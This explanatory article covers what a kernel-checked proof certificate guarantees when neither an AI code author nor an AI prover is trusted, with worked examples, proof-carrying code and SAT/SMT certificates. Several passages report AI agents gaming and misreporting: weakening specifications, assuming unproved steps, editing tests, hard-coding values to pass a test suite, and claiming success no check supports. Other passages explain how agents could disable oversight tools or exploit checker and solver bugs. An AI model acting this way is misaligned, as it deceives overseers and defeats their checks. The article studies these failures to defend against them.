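# What a valid proof certificate guarantees when neither the code's author nor the prover can be trusted

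## Programs, specifications, proofs and the program that checks them

In formal verification, people prove mathematically that a program does what they require of it. They first write the requirement as a *specification*, in a language precise enough for a machine to reason about. A *prover*, which may be a person, an AI model or a search tool, then looks for a proof that the program meets the specification. A complete proof that the prover writes down as data is called a *certificate*. A small program called the *kernel* checks the certificate step by step and accepts or rejects it.

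Such systems date from the 1970s, and for most of their history they have served mainly to catch honest mistakes. AI models now write both programs and proofs, which raises a harder case: someone must decide whether to run a program written by a model that may be hostile, with a proof from a prover that may be faulty. Understanding what the kernel's acceptance guarantees in that case requires a few ideas, and one very small program can introduce most of them.

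### The larger of two numbers

The program takes two whole numbers, x and y, and returns the larger. Prevosto's *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, an introduction to a specification language for C programs, gives it in one line: if x > y, return x; otherwise return y.

A *test* runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right answer. If the program is meant to return the larger of two integers, x and y, it should return 5 for 3 and 5, 0 for −2 and 0, and 7 for 7 and 7. A program that always returns y passes all three tests. A test with x greater than y would expose this error, but testing every possible input is impractical. An integer in C usually has 32 bits, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. An author can therefore make the function misbehave on a single pair that nobody is likely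 to test.

A specification gives no list of answers. It states what has to be true of every answer. Here, in words: the result is at least as large as each input, and it is one of the two inputs. In symbols, with m for the result, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ∀ for "for every":

∀x ∀y: (m ≥ x ∧ m ≥ y) ∧ (m = x ∨ m = y)

Both halves of the formula are necessary. Without the second, a program that always returned the largest integer the machine can hold would satisfy it, and without the first, a program that always returned x would too. Prevosto calls even the whole formula a partial specification, since it doesn't stop the function from altering other parts of memory while computing the right answer. That gap matters a good deal when the code's author is hostile.

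A proof covers all the pairs at once, because either x > y or x ≤ y. If x > y, the program returns x, which is at least x, greater than y, and one of the inputs. If x ≤ y, it returns y, which is at least x, at least y, and one of the inputs. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), gives a practical example of the difference from testing. Amazon Web Services modelled Cedar, its language for access permissions, in Lean, a *proof assistant* (a program for writing and checking formal proofs). The work exposed four bugs that testing had missed.

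### What a kernel does with a certificate

The argument just given relies on a reader who fills small gaps without noticing them. A certificate may not leave any. Here is one for a single part of the specification, the claim that m ≥ y:

| Line | Formula | Rule | Lines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > y or x ≤ y | comparison of numbers | none |
| 2 | x > y | assumption | none |
| 3 | m = x | definition of the program | 2 |
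| 4 | m > y | replace equals by equals | 2, 3 |
| 5 | m ≥ y | "greater" implies "at least" | 4 |
| 6 | x ≤ y | assumption | none |
| 7 | m = y | definition of the program | 6 |
| 8 | m ≥ y | "equal" implies "at least" | 7 |
| 9 | m ≥ y | cases | 1, 2–5, 6–8 |

The kernel contains a fixed list of rules, each of which is a pattern, and it checks a proof by matching symbols against these patterns. The rule used at line 4 allows replacing x with m in an earlier line if another earlier line reads m = x. Lines 2 and 3 are x > y and m = x, so line 4 must be m > y, and it is. The rule used at line 9 applies only if line 1 has the form "A or B", one block of lines starts by assuming A and ends in the formula on line 9, and another block starts by assuming B and ends in the same formula.

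Suppose a faulty prover had put m = x on line 7. When x ≤ y, the program's definition gives m = y, so the two formulas differ and the kernel rejects the certificate. If every line passes, the last line must still be compared with the statement the user wanted, because a valid proof of an easier statement would not establish it.

Working kernels mostly use trees where this example uses a list. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes a teaching prover for arithmetic whose checker is 234 lines long. Its certificates have one kind of node for each rule of logic. Anybody can build a node, so building one proves nothing. The checker accepts a node for "A implies B" only if it accepts the tree beneath it as a proof of B with A added to the assumptions. A node for induction (the rule for proving something about all the natural numbers) must contain a proof for zero and a proof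 of the step from each number to the next.

The developers learned from a sibling tool, Lambda Lab, to insist on the final check. A 2026 audit found that Lambda Lab's interactive part could report a finished proof where none existed, because the tool treated that part's own record of success as final. Lambda Lab was then changed to send every finished proof through the checker.

In Lean, a statement is a *type*, meaning a kind of data, and a proof of it is a piece of data of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. According to the online book *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the kernel first confirms, for each entry in a file of proofs, that the name is not already in use and that the statement is well formed. For a theorem, it then works out the type of the proof and compares that type with the statement.

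*Low level format* documents an old version of Lean's format for such files. In that version, the function that returns its own input (read as a proof, it shows that A implies A) takes thirteen short lines. Each of the first twelve assigns a number to a name or a fragment of a formula. The last line, `#DEF 2 3 | 4 6`, declares an entry whose name is item 2, whose statement is expression 4 and whose proof is expression 6. The 3 is a technical parameter.

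### Why finding a proof is hard and checking one is easy

Checking the nine lines above takes nine applications of a rule and one comparison at the end. Finding them means choosing a move at each line. If fifty moves were possible each time, there would be 50⁹, or about two million billion, sequences of nine moves, nearly all of them useless. A cleverer search doesn't solve the problem in general, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement of ordinary first-order logic, whether it has a proof.

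A proof often needs a step that the statement doesn't suggest. *P$^{3}$* (2026), a paper on planning a program and its proof together, extends the running example to a list of numbers, with the same two-part specification that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every element. One of its two programs works down the list recursively, and its proof follows the same structure. The other goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far. To prove that one correct, the prover first has to establish a more general fact about a pass that starts from an arbitrary number, then apply it to the program's actual starting number. Somebody has to think of that more general fact, but the kernel checks both proofs in the same way.

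Proofs now take far more work to write than to check. Mathlib, the shared mathematical library for Lean, held 266,437 theorems from 772 contributors in March 2026, by Freer and Subramanian's count. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs Lean's proof checkers on a common set of files, timed them on the whole library in late November. Lean's official kernel took 33.7 minutes of processor time, and the fastest checker took 63 seconds. A checker can reject a bad proof even faster. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, a results page for one checker, shows that the checker rejected a bogus 198-line file in 8 milliseconds because two expressions that had to be equal were not.

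Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI model Claude after about six weeks' work and released the proof on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the proof as correct the next day.

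"Easy" here means that checking takes no ingenuity, though it can still take a lot of computing. The blog Mathematics and Computation (2016) described the stored proofs of Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, as "half-digested stuff" because they leave out calculations that the checker then has to redo. The exported Riemann proof came to more than 61.5 billion bytes. ENTER.CO reported that two extra runs of Lean's official kernel were still going when its article appeared, although that kernel had already accepted each module separately.

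### Two ways to protect the rules

So far the certificate has been a file that somebody can keep, but some proof assistants never produce one. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) of 1972 did store its proofs, and they filled the memory. Paulson (2022) recalls in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that dozens of researchers shared its computer, which could address little more than one megabyte.

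For the next system, Edinburgh LCF, Milner found a way to discard proofs safely. The system has a protected type, "theorem", and the programming language allows only a short list of functions to create values of that type. Each function carries out one rule of logic. For example, one takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem "A" and returns the theorem "B"; given anything else, it returns an error. Other programs, however badly written, can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. Every value of type "theorem" has therefore been proved, even though the system no longer holds the steps. Paulson quotes Mike Gordon, who later led work on the HOL family of proof assistants, comparing this to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room for the rest of the argument. Isabelle and HOL Light both follow the LCF design, and Paulson's later history, *50 years of proof assistants*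 (2025), traces how it passed from Edinburgh to the HOL systems and Isabelle.

Lean and Rocq keep the proof. They meet what logicians call the *de Bruijn criterion*, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn: the system stores the low-level proof in full, and a small separate program can recheck it. Anyone who doubts the result can write a second kernel for the same logic, an *independent checker*, and run the stored proof through it. As Paulson puts the attraction, such a person has to trust only their own program and the logic itself. Someone who doubts an LCF system has to trust the kernel inside it, because there is nothing to carry away and check elsewhere. (The line is not perfectly sharp: Isabelle can also record its proofs on request.)

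One wrong inference function is enough to let false theorems into an LCF system, as noted in Peano Lab's documentation, and one error in the checker does the same in the other design. But a stored certificate has a practical advantage against a prover that may be trying to deceive, because a sceptic can check it on another machine with other software. Paulson imagined a contractor who cuts corners on a verified operating system and conceals it, and he wrote that building proof assistants to withstand such a person "smacks of paranoia". When the contractor is an AI model whose intentions are unknown, however, the possibility of such deception is the ordinary starting assumption.

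### Axioms, contradictions and what has to be correct

An *axiom* is a statement that a proof uses without proving it. Lean has three standard axioms, which Freer and Subramanian explain: two statements that imply each other are equal; if objects are sorted into classes by some equivalence, equivalent objects give the same class; and one can choose an element from any collection that is not empty. Most mathematicians use all three without hesitation. A prover allowed to add a fourth axiom could add the specification itself and then finish the proof in one line.

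A *soundness bug* is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. The opposite error, rejecting a valid proof, wastes time but certifies nothing false, so the Lean Kernel Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept. The extreme case is a *proof of False*, an accepted proof of a contradiction. If a kernel accepts both a statement P and its opposite, not-P, then any statement Q can be proved from them.

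1. P holds, so "P or Q" holds.
2. Not-P holds as well, which rules out the first half of "P or Q".
3. Therefore Q holds.

These lines work for any Q. If Q is "the program that always returns y meets the specification for the larger of two numbers", that program now has a valid certificate. A prover that knows of one contradiction anywhere in the system can therefore produce a valid certificate for any program and any specification. Kernels have had such errors. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a correct kernel should not accept a proof of False from any input file if the user permits only the three standard axioms.

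The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system for proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety. Its trusted base consists of the logic, the definition of safety and the checker, and totals less than 2,700 lines of code. Lean's official kernel has about 8,000. Both systems also depend on the operating system and processor working correctly, and anyone who runs a compiled Lean program must trust the compiler as well. The software that searches for proofs is outside the base, however large it is, because the checker verifies any proof it produces.

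## Why the guarantee does not depend on who wrote the code or the proof

Security engineers start from a *threat model*, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. In the threat model for this problem, the code's author may want to do harm, has read the kernel's source code and has had plenty of time to look for weaknesses in it. The prover may emit anything, including a valid certificate, a broken one, or a file built to confuse the software that reads it. The author and the prover may cooperate, and they may be the same AI model. The receiver, who has to decide whether to run the program, controls only the specification and the checking. The receiver writes the statement that needs a proof, fixes the list of permitted axioms, and runs the kernel on a machine that neither the author nor the prover can access.

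Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, describes a working system that rests on nearly the same assumptions. AI agents write all its code and proofs, and people review only the specifications. An agent might weaken a specification until it is trivial, assume an awkward step instead of proving it, edit the tests, exploit a bug in a checker, or report a success that no check supports. Philipp cites a report from industry of a coding agent that assumed the failing parts of a proof and still reported success.

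Philipp also attacked the system with planted defects. The verified checkers stopped every attack. The tools that enforce the rest of the process had six gaps, which Philipp then fixed. However, these tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could deliberately disable them. A receiver who expects hostility has to move such tools where the agents cannot access them.

### The argument

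Let S(c) be the statement that program c meets the specification. A kernel K is *sound* if it accepts proofs only of true statements. The central claim is then a short theorem:

*If K is sound, then for every program c and every certificate p, if K accepts p as a proof of S(c), then S(c) is true.*

If the kernel K is sound, it accepts proofs only of true statements, so when it accepts a proof of S(c), S(c) is true. The harder part is showing that K is sound, which we do by going through an accepted certificate from top to bottom. The axioms are true, and each rule gives a true line when applied to true lines. (Inside a block that starts with an assumption, "true" means true whenever the assumption holds.) So every line is true, including the last, which is S(c). This argument depends on the axioms, the rules and the kernel's code, but not on where the lines came from, so it holds whether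 the prover reasoned its way to them, guessed them or chose them maliciously.

The theorem holds for every pair of program and certificate, including any pair an adversary chooses. Even if the author and the prover cooperate, study K for a year and have more computing power than anyone else, they must still submit a program and a certificate, and the theorem covers that pair. A statistical guarantee is much weaker here. If 99.9% of the programs that pass some review are correct, that figure describes the programs usually submitted, and a hostile author would submit one of the other 0.1% every time.

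*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a system in which an AI model fills gaps in a program and a compiler checks each piece before it runs. Its threat model treats the AI model as "potentially byzantine", meaning that it may misbehave in any way. The compiler's guarantees "hold against any model, honest or not".

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) separates soundness into two parts. The checking program must apply the rules correctly, and the theory, meaning the axioms and rules themselves, must not prove false statements. For many safety properties, the theory only needs to be *consistent*, that is, free of contradictions. Logicians call these properties Π₁ statements. They have the form "for every number n, P(n) holds", where a machine can check P(n) for each n. If such a statement is false, it fails for some n, and a finite calculation shows this. The theory can reproduce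 that calculation as a proof, so if it also proved the general statement, it would contain a contradiction. "At every step n, the program stays inside its own memory" has this form. So does the specification for a program that returns the larger of two numbers, since anyone can run the program on a given pair and compare.

The theorem also has a *contrapositive*, the same claim turned round. If K accepted a proof of S(c) and S(c) is false, then at least one of these assumptions has failed:

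1. The theory is consistent, or, for statements of a more complicated form, its axioms and rules are true.
2. The kernel's code applies the rules correctly, and the machine runs that code correctly.
3. The kernel checked the statement S(c) itself, for the program that the receiver is going to run, with no axioms beyond the permitted ones.

None of the listed assumptions concern the author or the prover. Kernels sometimes fail the second assumption. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of an OpenAI model, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the repair.

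Lean's creator, de Moura, goes further in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), writing that when something breaks, you know exactly which assumption failed. The contrapositive shows only that some assumption on the list failed, and somebody still has to find out which. The list also doesn't help when a program does harm that the specification never ruled out, because then S(c) is true and every assumption may hold. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration that used Lean, likewise warns that although readers can trust a checked proof as far as they can trust the kernel, Lean offers no protection against a person or an AI tool that states the wrong theorem.

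### A sabotaged program and two proofs

Suppose a hostile author submits a program that is supposed to return the larger of two numbers, x and y. If x = 73,001 and y = 12, the program returns y. For every other pair, it returns x if x > y and y otherwise. The program is wrong for one of the 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. For that pair, the result m is 12, which violates the specification's requirement that m be at least x.

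The program has three branches, and each runs under its own condition:

- A: x = 73,001 and y = 12
- B: A is false, and x > y
- C: A is false, and x ≤ y

The prover sends the following certificate for the claim that m ≥ x.

| Line | Formula | Rule | Lines used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or B or C | comparison of numbers | none |
| 2 | B | assumption | none |
| 3 | m = x | definition of the program | 2 |
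| 4 | m ≥ x | "equal" implies "at least" | 3 |
| 5 | C | assumption | none |
| 6 | x ≤ y | part of C | 5 |
| 7 | m = y | definition of the program | 5 |
| 8 | m ≥ x | replace equals by equals | 6, 7 |
| 9 | m ≥ x | cases | 1, 2–4, 5–8 |

Lines 1 to 8 are correct. At line 9, the rule for cases requires one block of lines for each alternative on line 1. Line 1 has three alternatives, but the certificate has blocks only for B and C, so the kernel rejects it at line 9.

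The prover could try to repair the certificate by shortening line 1 to "B or C", but no rule yields that line, because B and C are both false for the sabotaged pair. It could add a block that starts from A and puts m = x, but under A the program's definition gives m = y. A correct version of that block gives m = 12 and x = 73,001, and no rule derives m ≥ x from those values. Every other attempt will also fail, because the claim is false and a sound kernel accepts no certificate for a false claim. The prover could produce a valid certificate for m ≥ y, which the sabotaged program satisfies, but the receiver asked for a certificate for the whole specification.

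Now suppose the same prover gets the correct program, which has only the two ordinary branches. It writes that x > y or x ≤ y; that if x > y, then m = x and so m ≥ x; and that if x ≤ y, then m = y and so m ≥ x. The proof has a block for each branch, and the kernel accepts it. The prover is no more reliable than before, but the kernel does not take its record as input. If the kernel is sound, a receiver who rejected this certificate because of its source would lose a correct program and gain no safety.

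*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) relies on this property.

*Agentic Verification of Software Systems* describes AutoRocq, a tool that uses GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, to write proofs for the proof assistant Rocq. The paper argues that using an untrusted model is acceptable because misleading output fails the kernel's check.

Real provers do skip cases. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) prints an attempt by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model for writing Lean proofs, at a problem from the 1997 Putnam mathematics competition. The attempt looked like a complete proof by induction, with a base case, an inductive step and some closing lines, and it compiled. But the model had never proved the inductive step, and Lean had filled the gap with a placeholder axiom. The server that processed the proof had searched its text for the word that normally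 marks such a gap and hadn't found it. When the researchers added a check that lists the axioms behind the theorem, the placeholder appeared in the list. The proof therefore failed the third assumption above, because it used an axiom that nobody had permitted.

### Why tests give no such protection

The sabotaged program would probably pass testing. A billion random tests have about one chance in 18 billion of including the bad pair. If the author can read the tests in advance, the author can pick a pair that isn't among them, which makes the chance zero. The receiver can prevent this by drawing new random tests after the code arrives, but the chance that a billion of them include the bad pair is still only about one in 18 billion.

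De Moura argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can fit itself to any fixed testing strategy, and gives a milder example with no adversary. AI agents at Anthropic built a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, and it contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. De Moura adds that "a proof cannot be gamed", which is true of the statement proved, but an author can still exploit whatever the statement leaves out.

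Some errors escape even a test on the right input. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics-processor program, about 300 lines long, that multiplies two matrices using many threads that run at once and share memory. In each round, the threads copy a block of numbers into shared memory, read from it, and then wait at a *barrier* instruction until all of them have finished reading. Without the barrier, one thread may overwrite numbers that another still needs. On a given chip the reads may always happen to finish in time, so the faulty program can pass every test even though the programming language doesn't guarantee that order.

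LARK requires a proof in Lean that no two threads collide in this way. For the program without the barrier, the proof fails and yields a counterexample in which two threads access the same memory cell. Zhang and colleagues also tried LARK on ten programs from popular open-source software for running language models. It verified nine, and the tenth had a previously unreported collision of this kind. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, so rounding errors still need testing.

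### Proof-carrying code

The practice of accepting a stranger's program on the basis of an accompanying proof goes back to the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996) proposed it for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it *proof-carrying code*. ("Kernel" here means the core of an operating system, not a proof checker.) Their main example was the packet filter, a small program that looks at each packet arriving from a network and decides whether to deliver it to an application. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a faulty or hostile one can do great damage there.

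1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. For packet filters, the code may read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, and it must leave certain registers alone.
2. The producer sends machine code together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver computes a formula, the *safety predicate*, from the code that arrived. The software works backwards from the last instruction. For a read from an address it adds the condition that the address is readable, for a write that it is writable, and at a branch it requires the conditions of each path whenever the program would take that path.
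4. The receiver checks that the enclosed proof is a valid proof of that formula, and if so runs the code without further checks.

Tampering does no harm because the receiver computes the formula. Anyone who alters the code will almost certainly change the formula, so the old proof no longer proves it. An altered proof is either invalid or proves some other formula. If someone alters both and they still match, the new program also obeys the policy, and the receiver can safely run it. Necula and Lee's safety theorem, like the theorem about K, holds for any program. If the program's predicate has a proof, then no run from a permitted starting state reaches a forbidden memory access.

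The four filters had between 8 and 47 instructions. A checker written in about five pages of C checked each proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The filters then ran about ten times faster than the interpreted filters in common use.

Many systems instead rely on a digital signature, which shows who issued a program but not whether it is safe. Necula objected in *Proof-Carrying Code* that such a scheme depends on personal authority, and that even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. With a proof, the receiver has to trust only a simple checking algorithm and the safety policy.

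Andrew Appel and colleagues set out to measure how small that trusted part could be. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, it is 2,668 lines long. Only 803 of those lines are C code, and the other 1,865 are axioms and definitions. Most of the axioms and definitions describe the instructions of the Sparc processor, because a theorem about safe machine code must include a definition of what each instruction does. Java virtual machines, which did a similar job at the time, had trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines.

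The checker is designed on the assumption that the proof comes from an adversary. The adversary supplies only the proof, and the receiver supplies the axioms and the statement to be proved. The checker calls no library functions, since an adversary might know of a bug in one. It compiles to 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read in case the compiler is malicious. It could still handle large proofs, and checked a sample of 287,285 lines in 9.4 seconds on an ordinary PC of the day.

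Linux developers have recently returned to the idea. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the operating system, but its built-in verifier rejects some safe ones because its analysis is too coarse. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed that software on the user's side do the difficult reasoning and return a proof for Linux to check. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) discussed this proposal alongside two earlier systems, Exoverifier and VEP, that also separate finding a proof from checking it.

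### How much suspicion is reasonable

In 2022, Paulson imagined a dishonest contractor who might even tamper with the way a proof assistant reads and displays formulas. He thought precautions against such a person were excessive and was more concerned about wrong definitions, which honest people can also write.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for its strictest procedure. The receiver usually can't tell whether a particular model meant harm, and so handles the proof as if it did.

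Intent plays no part in the theorem, but it affects how likely the theorem's assumptions are to hold, because a hostile prover looks for soundness bugs that an honest one would hit only by accident. Appel and colleagues made this point two decades before Paulson's remark, in reply to Robert Pollack, who had written that a bug in the compiler or the machine was unlikely to make a checker accept a bad proof.

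They answered that this may be true of honest proofs, but that an adversary can study copies of both the checker and the compiler and design a proof to exploit any bug it finds.

They also cited a count of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first browsers that ran Java. At that rate, their own 2,668 lines would contain about one. The comparison is rough, since a small and carefully written checker should have fewer bugs per line than an early browser, but it shows why a kernel that works well enough for a colleague's proofs may be unsafe for checking a stranger's.

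### What a missing certificate means

Under the theorem, acceptance implies S(c), but rejection implies nothing about c. If the prover had left out a case in its proof for the honest program, the kernel would have rejected that certificate too, even though the program was correct. In LARK, a rejection likewise implies nothing about the program, and Philipp treats the verdict "not certified" the same way. A correct program may be rejected because the prover lacked skill or because the checker doesn't support the form of a correct certificate. Some true statements also have no proof in a given theory, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 for every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and whose axioms can be listed by an algorithm.

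An adversary can withhold a certificate for a good program, or supply certificates only for the programs it wants the receiver to run. It can also make checking slow. Necula and Lee warned that a proof can be exponentially larger than its program, especially when the program contains a long sequence of conditionals with no loop between them. Forty yes-or-no tests in a row allow more than a trillion paths, and a hostile author could write such a program.

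The receiver's defence is to set a limit on file size and checking time in advance and reject any certificate that exceeds it. A limit can't cause the kernel to accept anything it would otherwise have refused, so it preserves soundness, though it also excludes some correct programs. Necula and Lee also describe a way to keep proofs short, in which the producer states facts that hold at chosen points in the program and proves the code between those points one section at a time. A receiver who runs out of time can send the program back and ask for a proof in that form.

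## Provers that answer without giving a proof, and how their answers are made checkable

Many of the tools that programmers use to verify code, including Dafny, F* and Verus, deliver only a verdict, without a certificate. The programmer writes a specification next to the code, and the tool translates both into formulas and sends them to an *SMT solver*, usually Z3. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values can make a formula true. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where the theories are subjects such as arithmetic.

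The formula is the negation of what the programmer hopes to prove. For the program that returns the larger of two numbers, it is true when m is the program's result for x and y and m violates the specification. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no such numbers exist, so the program is correct. *Interfacing with an SMT solver*, a chapter of the F* tutorial, checks the same function against the same specification, and F* accepts Z3's answer without building a proof.

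Given the sabotaged program, a solver should answer "satisfiable" and supply x = 73,001 and y = 12, which anyone can check by running the program on that pair. An answer of "unsatisfiable" comes with no such evidence, so nobody can tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

The receiver can avoid trusting the prover only if a sound kernel checks the prover's proofs. Here the solver is the prover and no kernel checks its answers, so the solver is part of the trusted computing base. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) counts 519,367 lines of code in Z3 and 358,294 in its main rival, cvc5, compared with about 8,000 in Lean's official kernel. Both solvers can produce proofs, but program verifiers don't check them.

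A hostile author can exploit a bug in the solver without controlling the solver. The author chooses the program, which determines the formula, and can privately try different programs until the solver wrongly answers "unsatisfiable".

People disagree about how much such bugs matter in practice. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes finding bugs in verifiers by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a tool large numbers of generated inputs. Fuzzing exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analyser for C programs, and soundness bugs in commercial tools that chip designers use to approve hardware. The paper also expresses doubt ("not fully sold") about how dangerous such bugs are. That doubt is reasonable when users are honest, but much harder to defend when the code's author is searching for a bug.

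### From the program to the verdict

Shah and colleagues follow one Verus function from source code to query. The function goes through a list of numbers and keeps an upper bound for those it has passed. Verus can't prove the function correct unaided, so the programmer adds a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here, the invariant is that the bound is at least as large as every element so far. Verus must then prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the specification at the end. Each of these becomes a separate query. The second query is about 6,000 lines long, mostly because Verus adds axioms about lists and other standard constructs.

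An error can enter at every stage between the program and the verdict:

| Stage | What happens | An error that would pass unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | The programmer writes the specification and may mark some facts as assumed | An assumption is false |
| Front end | Verus translates Rust into simpler internal languages, the last of them called AIR | The translation behaves differently from the Rust program |
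| Condition | Verus turns the AIR program into a formula | The formula omits a path through the program |
| Query | Verus prints the formula in SMT-LIB, the solvers' standard language, and adds its axioms | The axioms contradict each other, which makes every query unsatisfiable |
| Preprocessing | The solver simplifies the query | The simpler formula has a different meaning |
| Search | The solver looks for values that satisfy it | The solver wrongly rules out a case |
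| Report | Verus reads the answer and prints a verdict | The verdict doesn't match the answer |

An error of the kind in the last column looks like a successful verification, whereas users notice errors in the other direction because a correct program fails to verify. Only the annotations are easy to inspect, and Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the forms an assumption can take.

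Proof-carrying code also required trust in the receiver's own software, which computed the formula that needed a proof. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *AGORA* that this component alone had 23,000 lines in one such system for Java. Their design removes the solver from the trusted base without requiring a certificate from it. It publishes the formulas and pays a bounty to anyone who finds a flaw in the program. The result then depends on the bounty attracting enough honest and capable people, an assumption that a certificate doesn't need.

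### A certificate for "unsatisfiable"

The method is simplest for *SAT solvers*, which handle only variables that are true or false. Their input is a list of *clauses*. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

No assignment satisfies all four, and a certificate in the LRAT format proves this in two steps. Each step adds a clause and gives *hints*, the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it, in the order the checker should use them.

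Step 5 adds the clause "x", with hints 1 and 2. The checker assumes x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false because x and not-y are both false. This contradiction means x must be true, so the checker adds clause 5.

Step 6 adds the *empty clause*, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is left with no true alternative. The empty clause has no alternatives, so no assignment of truth values can satisfy it. Since it follows from the four original clauses, no assignment can satisfy all four.

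With 1 standing for x and 2 for y, the whole certificate is two lines, `5 1 0 1 2 0` and `6 0 5 3 4 0`. Each line contains the new clause's number, the clause, a zero, the hints and another zero.

Suppose clause 4 were missing. Setting both variables to true would satisfy the other three clauses, but a faulty solver might still answer "unsatisfiable". Its certificate would fail at step 6 whatever hints the solver supplied, because clauses 5 and 3 make x and y true, and no remaining clause is then false.

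The hints spare the checker a search. In DRAT, an older format, the checker had to find the useful clauses itself, which was the slowest part of its work. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT so that a checker could be simple enough to prove correct, and presented one checker built in Coq and another in ACL2, a second proof assistant. An unverified program adds the hints. It might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, which is harmless because the theorem about the checker holds for every certificate, whatever its source.

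LRAT allows two other kinds of step. A deletion removes a clause the proof no longer needs, which saves memory and can't make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable. A *RAT* step adds a clause that doesn't follow from the others but leaves the list satisfiable if it was satisfiable before. Solvers use RAT steps to exploit symmetry, for example.

Certificates can be enormous. In *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, Szeider (2026) checked 174 terabytes of them for a problem about points in the plane, reading each certificate as the solver wrote it, without storing any of them. A garbled or malicious stream can make the check fail but can't produce a false theorem. For speed, Lean runs the checker as compiled code and records the outcome as an extra axiom. A receiver who permits only the three standard axioms would therefore have to reject the result, while one who permits the extra axiom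 also trusts Lean's compiler.

### What an SMT certificate has to add

An SMT solver contains a SAT solver that treats statements such as "x > y" as opaque letters. Take the claim that the larger-of-two program returns an m with m ≥ x. Write A for x > y, B for m = x, C for m = y and D for m ≥ x. The program and the negated claim give three clauses:

1. not-A or B
2. A or C
3. not-D

The SAT solver can satisfy these clauses by making A and B true and C and D false. But B and not-D together mean that m both equals x and is less than x, so the solver's arithmetic component adds clause 4, "not-B or D". The SAT solver next tries making A, B and D false and C true, which would mean x ≤ y, m = y and m < x. The arithmetic component rules this out with clause 5, "A or not-C or D". The empty clause now follows with hints 3, 4, 1, 2 and 5.

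Clauses 4 and 5 are *theory lemmas*, facts of arithmetic that the program's text doesn't contain. An LRAT checker that accepted them without justification would accept false ones too, so the certificate has to justify each. For clause 5, the checker assumes that the clause is false, which gives x ≤ y, y = m and m < x. The certificate supplies a multiplier for each relation, in this case always 1. The checker multiplies each relation by its multiplier and adds the results to get x + y + m < y + m + x, or 0 < 0, which is impossible. This check takes only simple arithmetic, even when the multipliers are hard to find.

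Preprocessing needs justification as well, because a solver rarely works on the formula it received. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) describes how cvc5 eliminates terms defined by other terms and rewrites all arithmetic into sums in a standard form. A solver also replaces statements about all numbers with particular instances. If the certificate leaves out any of these changes, it may be a valid refutation of a different formula from the one the solver received.

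A proof format that covers everything needs many rules, and cvc5's has at least 662. *LEAN-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) translates cvc5's proofs into Lean and supports about 200 of these rules. The user has to prove any step that the tool can't translate, and Lean's kernel then checks the complete proof. SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one member, while Lean allows empty types, so the tool refuses a step that relies on a member unless Lean can establish that one exists. According to cvc5's *Proof format*, the solver's own calculus also treats certain operators differently from SMT-LIB.

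Shah and colleagues took a simpler approach with Sundance, a new solver of 13,612 lines. Sundance records every clause that its components add, and a separate tool checks the record. The format can't express simplifications, so Sundance makes very few. The tool confirmed every proof from their experiments except one, on which it ran out of time. It can also call other SMT solvers to confirm the theory lemmas, but a receiver who relies on that option must again trust a solver.

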